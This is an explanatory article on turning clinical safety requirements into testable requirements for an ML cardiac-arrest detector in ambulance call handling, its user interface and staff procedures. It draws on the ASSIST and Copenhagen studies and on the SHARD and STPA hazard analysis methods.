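# Turning clinical safety requirements into requirements for a machine-learning model and its user interface

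## What has to be decomposed, and why a learned component makes it difficult

A clinical safety requirement states what a health service must do or avoid so that patients do not come to harm. Engineers call it a system-level safety requirement when it applies to the service as a whole. Some services now use software that learned its behaviour from data, and a developer cannot build or test such software against a sentence like "no cardiac arrest should go unnoticed". Someone has to refine that sentence into narrower requirements for how many arrests the software must detect, how often it may raise a false alarm, and how soon staff must notice an alert. This process is called decomposition. It goes together with allocation, which means deciding which part of the service must satisfy each narrower requirement. That part may be the software, a member of staff, a procedure or a piece of equipment.

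Emergency calls show why this work matters. Someone in cardiac arrest can't call an ambulance, so the call handler has to recognise from another person's description that the heart has stopped, then send a crew and talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Handlers miss around 25% of cardiac arrests outside hospital (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022, *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*), and each minute of delay to defibrillation, the electric shock that can restore a normal rhythm, cuts the probability of survival by 10%.

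The 25% comes from a study in Copenhagen, but the share of arrests that dispatchers recognise varies widely between studies. *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle* gives a range of 46% to 98%. A service that wants to set a target therefore has to measure its own recognition rate first. Estimates of how much delay reduces survival vary less. A 2025 scoping review, *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, reports that survival falls by 7–10% for each minute without intervention.

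### The ASSIST project

The Welsh Ambulance Service wanted to know whether software could safely help its call handlers. *Using AI to reduce risks of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests in Wales* (LifeStories Magazine, 2022) reports that a project called ASSIST began studying this in December 2020. The software, made by the Danish company Corti, analyses the audio of a live call and flags signs of cardiac arrest to the handler, who makes the final decision. Corti had trained it on American and Australian English, Danish and Swedish, and was still testing it on British English when Sujan and colleagues published the project's protocol.

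The protocol's goal was a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Sujan and colleagues planned to build it in three steps. First, they would analyse the hazards, or situations that could lead to patient harm if uncontrolled, and outline a safety argument around the resulting requirements. Second, they would refine the requirements on the clinical system into concrete ones for the AI system, covering both its machine-learning components and its user interface. The protocol describes this step in one sentence. Third, they would test the system in a simulated environment and measure time to recognition, time to action, and the call handlers' experience and workload.

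The University of York's progress page *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)*, which seems to date from before early 2022, lists the clinical-level requirements as complete, based on staff interviews. It lists the safety case as started, and adaptation and testing as future work. Corti needed recordings of Welsh emergency calls, but most of the two-year project went on learning the rules and negotiating access, according to Rees, Holding and Sujan (2023) in *Information governance as a socio-technical process*. A voice can identify a person even after the name and address are removed. Asking callers for consent risked distressing people who had rung at a terrible moment, and the implied consent that covers direct care did not appear to extend to safety assurance.

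The University of York's undated case study, *More than research*, says that the platform "has not yet been deployed" in the Welsh service. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, state that the team "adapted" it, but the word appears in a table that puts the original project descriptions into the past tense, so it is weak evidence that the adaptation was finished. None of these publications reports a hazard analysis, a completed safety case or a test result. ASSIST therefore defines the problem well but is an unfinished example of how to solve it. A later British effort did obtain recordings. According to the Scottish Ambulance Service's *Emergency Call Artificial Intelligence Pilot Trial*, Corti trained its model on copies of Scottish calls between April and August 2025 while handlers worked as usual, and callers could opt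 out by email.

### From the clinical system down to the trained model

A requirement can apply at several levels, even though people in a control room may talk about "the AI" as one thing. The outermost level is the clinical system, which includes all the patients, staff, procedures, equipment and software involved in delivering care. A clinical pathway, the sequence of steps by which a patient is assessed and treated, runs through this system. The clinical system also contains the AI system that a supplier delivers, which has a user interface and an ML component. The ML component contains the trained model, whose behaviour is learned from data, and the processing of the model's inputs and outputs.

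The table gives one sample requirement at each depth. All the wording and all the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Layer | What belongs to it | Sample requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical system | Callers, patients, handlers, crews, procedures, software | When a caller can reach a patient in cardiac arrest, the handler starts CPR instructions within 150 seconds of the start of the call, in at least 80% of such calls. |
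| AI system | The supplier's whole product | An alert is on the handler's screen within 90 seconds of the start of the call, in at least 80% of cardiac arrest calls. |
| User interface | The alert and the handler's means of answering it | In simulated calls, handlers respond to at least 95% of alerts within 10 seconds, by starting instructions or by recording a reason not to. |
| ML component | Audio input, transcription, classifier, alert threshold | The component updates its score within 2 seconds of each phrase, and shows a fault when the sound is too poor to transcribe. |
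| Trained model | The classifier alone | On recorded calls kept out of training, the classifier flags at least 85% of cardiac arrests and at most 2% of other calls. |

The last row is a model requirement, a testable condition on the trained model's outputs, usually with a measure, a threshold and the cases it covers. It is also a performance requirement because it concerns the inputs expected in normal use. A robustness requirement would set how far the 85% may fall when the line is noisy or the caller has a strong regional accent. The interface row is an interface requirement, a testable condition on what users see or can enter, or on how well they perform a task with the interface. For each requirement, the developer and the service must agree on the acceptance criterion, the result that counts as a pass, before anyone runs the test.

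The difference between an ML component and a trained model is easy to overlook. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes the Copenhagen system as a neural network that turned the audio into text and passed it to a classifier, which judged whether the call concerned a cardiac arrest. If the network transcribes "not breathing" as "now breathing", the classifier may work as trained and still give the wrong answer. A team that tests the classifier only on clean, hand-typed transcripts will miss this failure.

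Meeting the requirement in a lower row does not guarantee meeting the one above it. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen in which the model detected more arrests than dispatchers did, but dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise a significantly larger share than dispatchers without them. Engineers therefore insist on traceability, the ability to follow each requirement up to the hazard it controls and down to the test that checks it. Without those links, a team can pass every test on the model and still not know whether anyone is safer.

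### Why ordinary software requirements fit badly

Hospitals have long relied on safety-critical software. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) points out that developers of infusion pumps and pacemakers have defined the critical functions tightly, so that the software behaves predictably. For example, a pump might be required to stop the motor and sound the alarm if the measured flow exceeds the set rate by more than 5%. A programmer implements this in a few lines of code, a reviewer checks the code against the requirement, and a tester tries flows 4% and 6% above the set rate.

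Nobody can write the equivalent rule for a cardiac arrest call. One caller says the patient is snoring, another says she has gone a funny colour, and a third is guessing from another room. If an expert could list the patterns of words that separate an arrest from a faint, a programmer could code the list and there would be little reason to train a model. Developers instead take past calls labelled with what turned out to be wrong with the patient, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels well. The labelled calls replace the written rule, so any omissions or errors in them carry over into the model without anybody having decided on them.

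Habli and colleagues go further and argue that no concrete specification can fully represent the intended function of such a system, because the function is so diverse that developers and clinicians only partly understand it. Their example is AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London that recommends doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses 48 features of the electronic patient record, but some of the fluid a patient loses cannot be recorded electronically. The system could therefore recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor at the bedside can see already has too much. This could happen without any bug in the code, because the specification is incomplete.

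Specifications of ordinary software are also incomplete, but a programmer who meets a gap has to choose how to fill it, and a reviewer can find that choice in the code. In a trained model, the gap is filled by whatever pattern fit the training examples, and a reviewer cannot read that pattern from the model's parameters. An engineer can therefore trace a requirement to a data set and a test, but usually not to the part of the model that implements it.

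A learned component also makes errors at some rate even when its developers have built it correctly. In Copenhagen, Blomberg and colleagues examined 169,049 calls that the model had processed, of which 1,110 concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest. The model detected 85.0% of the arrests, more than the dispatchers' 77.5%, but still missed about 167. Under a requirement of the ordinary form, "the system shall raise an alert when the patient is in cardiac arrest", each missed arrest is a defect and no model would pass. The requirement has to state a rate instead, along with the calls it applies to, and the test needs enough of those calls to measure it.

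A model's error rates also depend partly on where people set its alert threshold, known as its operating point. The Copenhagen model computed a probability of cardiac arrest every second, and an alert could go out once the probability passed a preset threshold. A lower threshold catches more arrests but produces more false alarms. Because fewer than one call in a hundred is an arrest, most alerts can be false even when the model wrongly flags few of the other calls. The Copenhagen model wrongly flagged 2.6% of those calls, and only 17.8% of its alerts were correct. Training does not determine the right threshold, so someone has to weigh missed arrests against ambulances sent unnecessarily and handlers learning to ignore the alerts. Trusting the model too much is also dangerous. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking. A handler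 who takes the absence of an alert as reassurance may recognise fewer arrests than one working without the model.

Overall accuracy is close to useless as a safety requirement when the dangerous cases are rare. The trial's figures imply that the model classified about 97.3% of all calls correctly. A model that never raised an alert would have been right on 99.3% of them, but it would have missed all 1,110 arrests.

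Counting arrests separately removes that illusion but can still hide poor performance on Welsh calls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Welsh test set holds 1,000 arrest calls, 980 in English and 20 in Welsh, and that a model detects 850 of the English calls and 5 of the Welsh ones. It would detect 85.5% of arrests and pass the sample requirement in the table, while missing three-quarters of the arrests reported in Welsh. This problem is hard to fix by measurement alone, because 20 calls are so few. Even if the model had detected 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 68% to 99%. Sujan and colleagues noted that few arrest calls come in Welsh, which makes training difficult, and said the developers would have to argue, with evidence, that the system could handle them.

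Similar gaps appear wherever real cases differ from the training data. Preston and colleagues cite a study of skin lesions in which a model beat clinicians on images like those it had learned from, but did significantly worse on images from elsewhere. In Seattle, a 2019 memo warned that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race. The fire department had not addressed the warning when it began using AI on live medical calls in 2023, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). Habli and colleagues observe that technologists often know about such weaknesses as technical properties of a model but fail to trace them to patient harm. Decomposition is supposed to force that step by starting from the harm and identifying which errors, on which patients, would cause it.

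### The standards that call for this work

Most of the relevant requirements come from two English standards and three international ones. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains the English standards, which are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012 and under review in 2026. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems. It requires a documented process for managing clinical risk, a named Clinical Safety Officer, a safety case report and a hazard log, which records each hazard with its causes, severity, controls and remaining risk. DCB0160 requires the organisation that deploys the system to assess the risks of using it in its own setting.

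The link between the two standards matters for allocation. A manufacturer may decide that software cannot control a particular risk and leave the hospital to control it, for example through training or staffing. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to tell the deployer about each control it has transferred, and DCB0160 requires the deployer to assess that control and put it in place. Both standards apply to a model that forms part of a health IT system, which seems to include one built into an ambulance service's call-handling software, but they do not apply to the software inside an insulin pump.

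ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software and AI that count as devices. Manufacturers use it to identify hazards and to evaluate and control the risks throughout the product's life. Unlike the two English standards, it covers harm to users as well as patients. Shahidipour notes that a manufacturer must disclose the remaining risks but need not share its ISO 14971 risk file, whereas it must give the deployer the DCB0129 safety case report. Where both standards apply, a manufacturer that complies with ISO 14971 must still comply with DCB0129.

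IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical device software. It sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could contribute to, and calls for written software requirements that the manufacturer can trace to system requirements, risk controls and tests. It suits the pump's few lines of code better than it suits a trained classifier. IEC 62366-1 covers usability. It requires the manufacturer to describe who will use the device and where, identify situations where a use error could cause harm, specify the interface accordingly, and evaluate it with users.

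None of the five specifies how many cardiac arrests a model may miss, or which calls to count them on. To set these requirements, developers need a method made for learned components, such as the University of York's six-stage AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems).

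## Describing the clinical pathway and finding the hazards

AMLAS starts from system-level safety requirements but does not supply them. NHS guidance on using it in healthcare, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, therefore asks manufacturers to analyse the hazards of the whole clinical pathway before they begin the first stage of AMLAS. If a team overlooks a hazard at this point, nobody will write a requirement for it.

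### Drawing the pathway as staff really work it

The analysis begins with a diagram, often a flow chart, of the steps a patient goes through. A diagram copied from the procedure manual would show what safety researchers call work-as-imagined, which often differs from work-as-done, meaning what staff actually do to cope with a complicated day. The University of York's *1.1 Identifying hazards* gives an example from prescribing. The rules may forbid staff from acting on a spoken medication order or an incomplete prescription. Software that enforced those rules could delay a drug the patient needs, and staff might work around it or stop using it.

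Work-as-done also affects the input to a cardiac arrest model. *To explain or not to explain?* reports that the Copenhagen system analyses the dispatcher's questions as well as the caller's answers. If experienced dispatchers skip a scripted question about breathing when a caller is panicking, the model loses evidence that its developers may have relied on. Observing dispatchers for a few hours might reveal this habit, which would not appear in the manual.

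The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is one way to describe work-as-done. *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* (2026) uses it to model wound care after surgery, based on 28 observations, before designing a robot to help with the task. FRAM describes work as a set of linked functions, each with up to six kinds of connection: input, output, precondition, resource, control and time. For example, when a handler recognises a cardiac arrest, the input is the caller's description, the output is a decision to start CPR instructions, and the control is the script of questions. A precondition is that someone can see the patient, and the main resource is the handler's attention. An alert adds a second input and uses some of that attention.

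FRAM does not treat every departure from the prescribed procedure as an error. *Where the rubber meets the road* explains that people constantly adjust to unclear conditions and limited resources. Most of these adjustments turn out well, and the few that fail look like mistakes only in hindsight.

A York project on infusion pumps in intensive care, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, combined FRAM with two other methods, one of which predicts human errors. Combining methods makes sense because FRAM shows how functions depend on one another but does not by itself list failures with their causes and safeguards. The project considered four scenarios with different degrees of automation and recommended that hazard analysis cover the clinical pathway or clinical system rather than the device alone.

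#### Who should be in the room

The NHS guidance warns that engineers and safety specialists are unlikely to identify the hazards correctly on their own. Clinicians know which steps matter and which people skip. They also raise needs outside the software. For an autonomous infusion pump, the University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* includes training that keeps clinicians' core skills fresh, so they can take over when the pump fails.

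For ASSIST, Sujan and colleagues planned 15 to 20 interviews with call handlers, paramedics, managers, IT staff, risk managers, educators and quality-improvement staff. All of them worked for the ambulance service, so the plan left out callers. In the Copenhagen trial, 46% of callers were alone when they rang. Someone who has had to hold a phone while doing chest compressions may notice hazards that nobody in the control room would.

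Other people may also see the model's output. EMRTS's *Algorithmic Assist* describes how two experienced critical-care staff in Wales monitor all emergency calls to find the rare cases that need a specialist team. If cardiac arrest flags appeared in the records these staff read, a false flag could draw their attention away from another patient. This hazard would not appear in a drawing that showed only the caller and the handler.

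#### What the drawing must show

For each step, the drawing should show who sees the model's output, when they see it, and what they can still do about it. The table below does this for an emergency call. The times are averages from the Copenhagen trial by Blomberg and colleagues, and individual calls varied widely.

| Point in the call | Who sees the model's output | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
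| The handler questions the caller | Nobody; the score changes, but the screen shows nothing | Repeat a question, or ask the caller to go to the patient |
| 83 seconds: the score passes the threshold | The handler, on the main screen | Act on the alert, ask more questions or dismiss it |
| 103 seconds: the handler recognises the arrest | The handler, if the alert came in time | Send a crew and start CPR instructions |
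| 150 seconds: CPR instructions begin | The handler, who may find a new alert distracting | Coach the caller until the crew arrives |
| After the call | Staff who review recordings | Learn from a missed arrest, too late for that patient |

The alert came only about 20 seconds before dispatchers would have recognised the arrest themselves. A delay of a few seconds in transcription, or in noticing the alert, would use up a good part of that lead.

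The first row contains a more serious problem, because a blank screen can mean either that the model has found no sign of an arrest or that it is not running. During the Copenhagen trial, downtime kept the model from processing about a quarter of the 226,130 calls received. The trial's design concealed from dispatchers which calls those were. In ordinary service, the screen could show whether the model is running, but only if someone writes that requirement.

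### SHARD: asking how each flow of information could go wrong

SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) is a variant of HAZOP, the hazard and operability study. HAZOP is a form of structured team brainstorming that dates from the 1960s. The team takes each part of a design and applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to prompt ideas about how it could depart from its purpose. SHARD applies five guide words to flows of information:

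- Omission: the information never arrives.
- Commission: information arrives when it should not.
- Early: it arrives too soon.
- Late: it arrives too late.
- Value: it arrives on time but is wrong.

For each deviation, the team writes down the possible causes, the effects, any existing protection and, where that protection is too weak, a change to the design. It helps to begin with the flow closest to the patient and work backwards. In an arrest, the patient comes to harm if nobody starts CPR, so the team begins with the handler's instructions to the caller. One cause of an omission, where the handler gives no instructions, is that the handler has not recognised the arrest. The team therefore works back to the alert, and the next table shows an illustrative analysis of it.

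| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No alert during an arrest | The score stays below the threshold, or the component is down | The handler takes the silence as reassurance |
| Commission | An alert when there is no arrest | The caller describes a deep sleeper or a seizure | The handler repeats questions, and learns to ignore alerts |
| Early | An alert before the handler has asked about breathing | One alarming phrase pushes the score up | The handler dismisses a correct alert for lack of evidence |
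| Late | An alert after the handler has begun CPR instructions | Slow transcription, or a caller who is slow to describe the patient | The alert saves no time and interrupts the coaching |
| Value | An alert attached to the wrong call | A fault when the service transfers a call | One handler gets a false alert and another gets none |

The team then moves back another step, to the flow of text from the transcriber to the classifier. A value deviation there, such as "now breathing" for "not breathing", is one cause of the omission in the first row. By working backwards, the team connects a transcription error to a patient who gets no CPR. Researchers have also applied SHARD to a model that recommends doses of blood-pressure drugs.

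A SHARD analysis is based on a drawing of the design, so it loses much of its value if the finished product differs from that design. The guide words also don't identify hazards by themselves, because somebody has to imagine how an alert could come "early" and why that would matter.

### STPA: asking who controls what

STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) comes from the work of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that most accidents in complex systems that rely on software begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. Analysts who look only for broken parts will miss these accidents.

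The team first names the losses it wants to prevent, such as a death that CPR could have averted, and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws a control structure, which shows who or what can direct each part of the system and what information comes back. In an emergency call, the handler directs the caller, the caller acts on the patient, and the handler gets information back from what the caller says. The model adds to the information the handler receives but directs nobody. A manager who sets the alert threshold directs the model, but a drawing of a single call would probably leave that manager out.

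Next, the team takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA uses four categories, shown here for the action "start CPR instructions":

- Not given: the handler gives no instructions although the patient is in arrest.
- Given when it is unsafe: the handler starts instructions for a patient who is breathing normally.
- Given at the wrong time: the handler suspects an arrest but waits for an alert to confirm it.
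- Stopped too soon or continued too long: the handler stops the instructions because the alert has vanished from the screen.

The team then asks why each unsafe action could occur. For human operators, the causes are usually missing or unclear feedback, a mistaken idea of how the system behaves, or gaps in procedures or training. For example, a handler might wait for an alert because the screen doesn't show whether the model is running, because training described the model as faster than people (which was true on average in Copenhagen), or because the procedure doesn't cover a suspicion without an alert. If a correct alert comes 30 seconds later, the patient has lost that time even though nothing in the system has broken.

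Finally, the team turns each cause into a constraint. For example, handlers must start instructions on their own judgement and never wait for an alert. The team decides during allocation whether the interface, the training or the procedure should enforce this constraint. Other researchers have used STPA on computer-aided diagnosis.

### Both methods on one system: a robot for mammography

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to MammoBot, a two-armed research prototype. The robot holds patients with weak upper bodies in position for a breast X-ray, because staff cannot stay beside them during the exposure. A radiographer, roboticists and representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association helped to draw a flow chart of the workflow. It labels each step as automated, manual or partly automated, and shows the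 conditions that must hold before the next step can begin.

The team applied SHARD's guide words to 18 steps and decisions, leaving out words that did not fit a given step. The SHARD tables list 77 deviations, 33 of which the team rated as high hazards. The STPA tables add 35 unsafe control actions by radiographers or patients, 19 of them rated high. They also list seven common user errors that could occur at any step, such as trusting the automation too much.

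SHARD found technical faults that the STPA did not cover, such as a software bug approving an unsafe arm movement or a stop command reaching only some of the motors. STPA found more problems involving human behaviour, such as a radiographer approving a movement plan without reviewing its safety margins or a frightened patient not saying that the robot was hurting her. The results differ partly because the team limited the STPA to human actions to avoid repeating the SHARD results. The study therefore shows that the two methods can complement each other, but it does not measure how many hazards each would have found alone.

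The team refined all 19 of its original requirements, ten because of SHARD, four because of STPA and five because of both. It also added eight new ones, three from SHARD, three from STPA and two from both. One original requirement said that the system must maintain the patient's posture during an X-ray and notify the radiographer of deviations. The refined version allows an exposure only when the posture is stable, the arms are still and the patient is ready, all at the same time. One new requirement, which came from STPA alone, is that the system must show when an automated decision is still provisional.

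Some of the new requirements still need work before anyone can test them. For instance, one requires a minimum period of stability after the patient moves but doesn't specify how many seconds.

Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misread system state rather than from broken components. The number of timing entries is weak evidence for this, because two of SHARD's five guide words concern timing and will always produce some. The severity ratings are better evidence. The team rated seven of the 12 "early" deviations as high hazards, including taking an X-ray before the patient is still. It rated only two of the 14 "late" deviations as high hazards and classed ten as annoyances.

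An emergency service should expect the severity of its hazards to differ from that in breast screening, because a patient who waits an extra minute for CPR may die, while one who waits an extra minute for a mammogram is uncomfortable. A team can borrow another project's guide words and table headings, but it has to rate the severity of its own hazards.

The MammoBot results come from a modelled workflow and expert judgement, and nobody has yet tested whether the new safeguards work. A team also can't prove that its list of hazards is complete. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), which describes another variant of HAZOP, states that no single technique can find every hazard. This is a good reason to use two methods that start from different questions, and to keep updating the hazard log once the system is in use.

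### Using AI to draft the analysis

Both methods are slow, and much of the work is filling in tables, so engineers have begun to give that work to large language models. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, reviewed 90 papers on AI help with safety analysis. In those papers, the models quickly produced useful candidate hazards, but they also missed rare ones, repeated themselves and proposed weak safeguards. Only a few of the papers dealt directly with medical devices. Most earlier work consists of case studies, according to *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on real hazard analyses from industry.

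There is little evidence on time saved. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that some vendors and consultants claim to cut certification effort by 60 to 80%. Siddique worries that a draft may anchor its reviewers. They may check the hazards it lists instead of looking for others, and doubt a hazard they found themselves if the draft lacks it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may then shorten the schedule.

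Siddique illustrates the effect with assumed numbers. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and an AI draft contains 65%. The reviewer's chance of spotting a hazard that the draft missed is 85% multiplied by four factors: 0.8 for thinking in the draft's categories, 0.3 for the share of effort left for searching, 0.7 for the findings the reviewer keeps despite the draft, and 0.6 for the shorter schedule. These cut the chance to about 9%. The final analysis contains 65% plus 9% of the remaining 35%, or about 68% of the hazards, which is fewer than the engineer finds alone.

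If the engineer completes an analysis first and then asks the AI for gaps, the same model gives about 90%. The result could hardly be below 85%, because one of the model's assumptions is that the AI only adds to the engineer's list. This order protects quality, but it doesn't save the time spent on the first analysis, which the engineer still has to do in full.

The result for AI-first drafting depends heavily on the assumptions, especially that a reviewer with 30% of the search time finds only 30% as much. It also depends on how good the draft is. Siddique's formula implies that AI-first drafting matches an engineer working alone once the draft contains about 84% of the hazards (the paper prints 74%, which does not follow from the formula). Current models may be closer to that level than the older ones in the tests Siddique cites. In one of those tests, Charalampidou and colleagues (2024)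 found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. No experiment has measured how strongly a draft anchors safety engineers.

Tetteh and colleagues address a different weakness, the language model's tendency to skip cases. Their tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and STPA category. The language model must fill each slot or explain why the combination does not apply. The engineer then judges the results, which takes a lot of reading because the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The slots cover only what is in the control structure, which the language model drafts freely. If the draft leaves out the manager who sets the alert threshold, the tool will create no slots for that manager's decisions. A cautious team would draw the pathway and the control structure itself,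 do a first analysis, and only then use AI to look for what the team missed.

### Three system-level requirements for the emergency-call example

The two short analyses of the emergency call identify three main hazards: handlers miss arrests, alerts come too late to help, and false alerts distract handlers. The next table gives a requirement on the whole ambulance service for each hazard. The targets are invented for illustration, and a real service would set them from its own data.

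| Hazard | System-level safety requirement |
|---|---|
| Missed arrests | Handlers recognise at least 85% of cardiac arrests during the call, in English and in Welsh. When the model is out of service, they recognise no smaller a share than before the service introduced it. |
| Late alerts | When a caller can reach a patient in cardiac arrest, the handler starts CPR instructions within 150 seconds of the start of the call, in at least 80% of such calls, and never waits for an alert. |
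| False alerts | False alerts lengthen other emergency calls by no more than 10 seconds on average, and handlers act on at least 95% of correct alerts. |

The requirement on missed arrests is based on what handlers recognise rather than what the model detects, because a correct alert does not help the patient if nobody acts on it. Its second sentence covers downtime and the loss of skill that relying on the model could cause.

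The requirement on late alerts measures the time to CPR instructions for the same reason. It is hard to meet, because in the Copenhagen trial dispatchers started instructions in only 63% of the arrests the model had flagged, after about 150 seconds on average.

The requirement on false alerts has two parts because a false alert can harm two different patients. It can delay help for the current patient, who may have a stroke or a severe bleed, while the handler asks again about breathing. The handler may also learn to dismiss alerts, and then dismiss a correct one weeks later when another patient is in cardiac arrest.

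## Dividing a safety requirement between the model, the interface, staff and other safeguards

The three requirements on the ambulance service state results, such as the share of arrests that handlers recognise, but not who or what has to produce them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) assigns that decision to the first stage of AMLAS. The team uses the system-level safety requirements, with descriptions of the system and its setting, to work out what the ML component has to contribute. The wording should not yet mention any learning technique or metric. For example, it could be "The component shall alert the handler to a cardiac arrest early enough to bring CPR forward".

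How strict the component's requirements must be depends on the other safeguards and people around it. Hawkins and colleagues ask the team to account for safeguards that involve no machine learning, because these can reduce the burden on the model. They also ask the team to account for people who oversee the model or take over when it fails. In cancer screening, for example, the acceptable rates of missed and false diagnoses depend partly on how closely a clinician checks the output. The team must also account for automation bias, which weakens that check.

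AMLAS assumes that the allocation is correct. Developers use it to argue that the component meets the requirements allocated to it, but they must justify those requirements in the safety case for the whole system. A developer can therefore complete all six stages properly and still deliver a model that does too little, if someone overestimated what staff would catch.

### Choosing a place for each control

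| Place | Reason to put a control there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The task needs judgement that nobody can write down as a rule, such as recognising an arrest from a stranger's description | It makes errors at some rate, and a reviewer cannot read its logic |
| Fixed rule in the software | The condition is exact and must always hold, such as never sending an alert to the wrong call | It covers only situations that someone foresaw |
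| User interface | Staff need a fact at a particular moment, such as whether the model is running | People can see a fact and not act on it |
| Staff procedure | The step needs a person's authority or knowledge, such as deciding to start CPR instructions | Staff adapt procedures under pressure |
| Training | Staff need a skill, or realistic expectations of the model | Skills fade and staff leave |
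| Other safeguards | A failure needs a backup with different weaknesses, such as a colleague who listens to doubtful calls | It takes staff time, and others may come to depend on it |

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer should first try to make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and training only for the risks that remain. This order reflects long experience that people overlook warnings. However, moving a task from a person to a trained model does not always make it safer. A fixed rule that caps a drug dose works the same way every time, whereas a model that recommends the dose will sometimes be wrong. Both are part of the design, but only the fixed rule gives the kind of assurance that justifies putting design first.

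A single constraint often needs controls in several places. For example, one STPA constraint is that handlers never wait for an alert. To support this, the interface should show whether the model is running, the procedure should direct handlers to start instructions as soon as they suspect an arrest, and training should include practice calls in which the patient is in arrest but no alert comes. A fixed rule in the software can also keep the CPR script unlocked whether or not an alert has appeared, but retraining the model would not stop handlers from waiting.

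#### "The clinician will check"

A team can easily close a hazard log entry by writing that a clinician will check the output. This is a requirement on a person, and it needs as much detail as a requirement on software. It needs to state who checks, what information they have, how long they have, and what percentage of errors they must catch, because leaving out the percentage in effect assumes that they will catch every error.

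Checking an alert also differs from checking for a missed one. If handlers doubt an alert, they can ask the caller again whether the patient is breathing. When there is no alert, they have nothing specific to check and can catch a miss only by assessing the whole call as if the model did not exist. Catching misses therefore depends on handlers still doing all the work in the calls where the model fails, even though it is supposed to reduce their workload.

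### How many arrests each part may miss

The following calculation shows how much depends on these assumptions. Its numbers are invented, although the first two are close to those measured in Copenhagen. Suppose handlers working alone miss 25% of cardiac arrests and the model misses 15%. Also suppose the service raises its target for recognising cardiac arrests from 85% to 90%, so handlers using the model may miss at most 10%.

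The optimistic calculation multiplies the two error rates. If handlers act on every alert, an arrest goes unnoticed only when both the handler and the model miss it. If their errors are also independent, this happens in 25% × 15% = 3.75% of arrests, comfortably within the target.

The handler's and the model's misses are unlikely to be independent, because both rely on the same call. Both may mistake the gasping that can follow a cardiac arrest for snoring, and a caller in a different room from the patient can provide little information to either. The two error rates alone are not enough to calculate how many cases both would miss. If one misses 25% of cases and the other misses 15%, the share missed by both could be anywhere from zero to 15%.

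Suppose handlers working alone would miss 60% of the arrests the model misses. Out of 1,000 arrests, the model misses 150, and handlers would miss 90 of those. Since handlers alone miss 250 arrests in all, the model must flag the other 160.

| Per 1,000 arrests | Model flags the call | Model misses the call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler alone would recognise the arrest | 690 | 60 | 750 |
| Handler alone would miss the arrest | 160 | 90 | 250 |
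| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The model can help only with the 160 arrests that it flags and that handlers would otherwise miss. If handlers ignore 30% of those alerts, perhaps because so many earlier alerts were false, they miss 48 of the 160, in addition to the 90 that neither they nor the model catches. The total share of arrests missed is then 9% + 4.8% = 13.8%, which is nearly four times the optimistic figure and above the target.

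The model can also do harm. In 60 of the 1,000 calls, the model misses an arrest that the handler alone would have recognised. If the lack of an alert reassures handlers in a tenth of these calls, they miss six more arrests, and the total missed rises to 14.4%.

#### Why a better alert is not enough

One response is to improve the interface until handlers heed more of the alerts. The target allows 100 missed arrests per 1,000. The 90 that both miss and the six lost to false reassurance account for 96 of these, so handlers may ignore only four of the 160 alerts that matter and would have to heed 97.5% of them. To show this with 95% confidence, a test would need at least 119 such alerts with none ignored.

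The calculation also shows a flaw in the previous analysis's requirement that handlers act on at least 95% of correct alerts. Most correct alerts concern arrests that handlers would have recognised anyway. If handlers act on all 690 of those alerts, as well as the 112 they heed among the remaining 160, they act on 802 out of 850, or 94.4%. A service could therefore almost meet the 95% requirement while handlers ignored three in ten of the alerts for arrests they would otherwise miss. The requirement should count only calls that handlers working alone would miss. A tester can approximate these with recordings of arrests that other handlers failed to recognise.

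#### Changing the model requirement as well

A formula shows how much better the model would have to be. Let *m* be the share of arrests the model misses and *i* the share of the important alerts that handlers ignore. If the other assumptions hold, the share of arrests missed is:

0.6*m* + 0.04*m* + *i*(0.25 − 0.6*m*)

The first term is the arrests that both miss. The second is a tenth of the arrests that only the handler would have caught (0.4*m*). The third is the arrests that handlers would have missed and whose alerts they ignore. With *m* at 15% and *i* at 30%, the formula gives 14.4% again.

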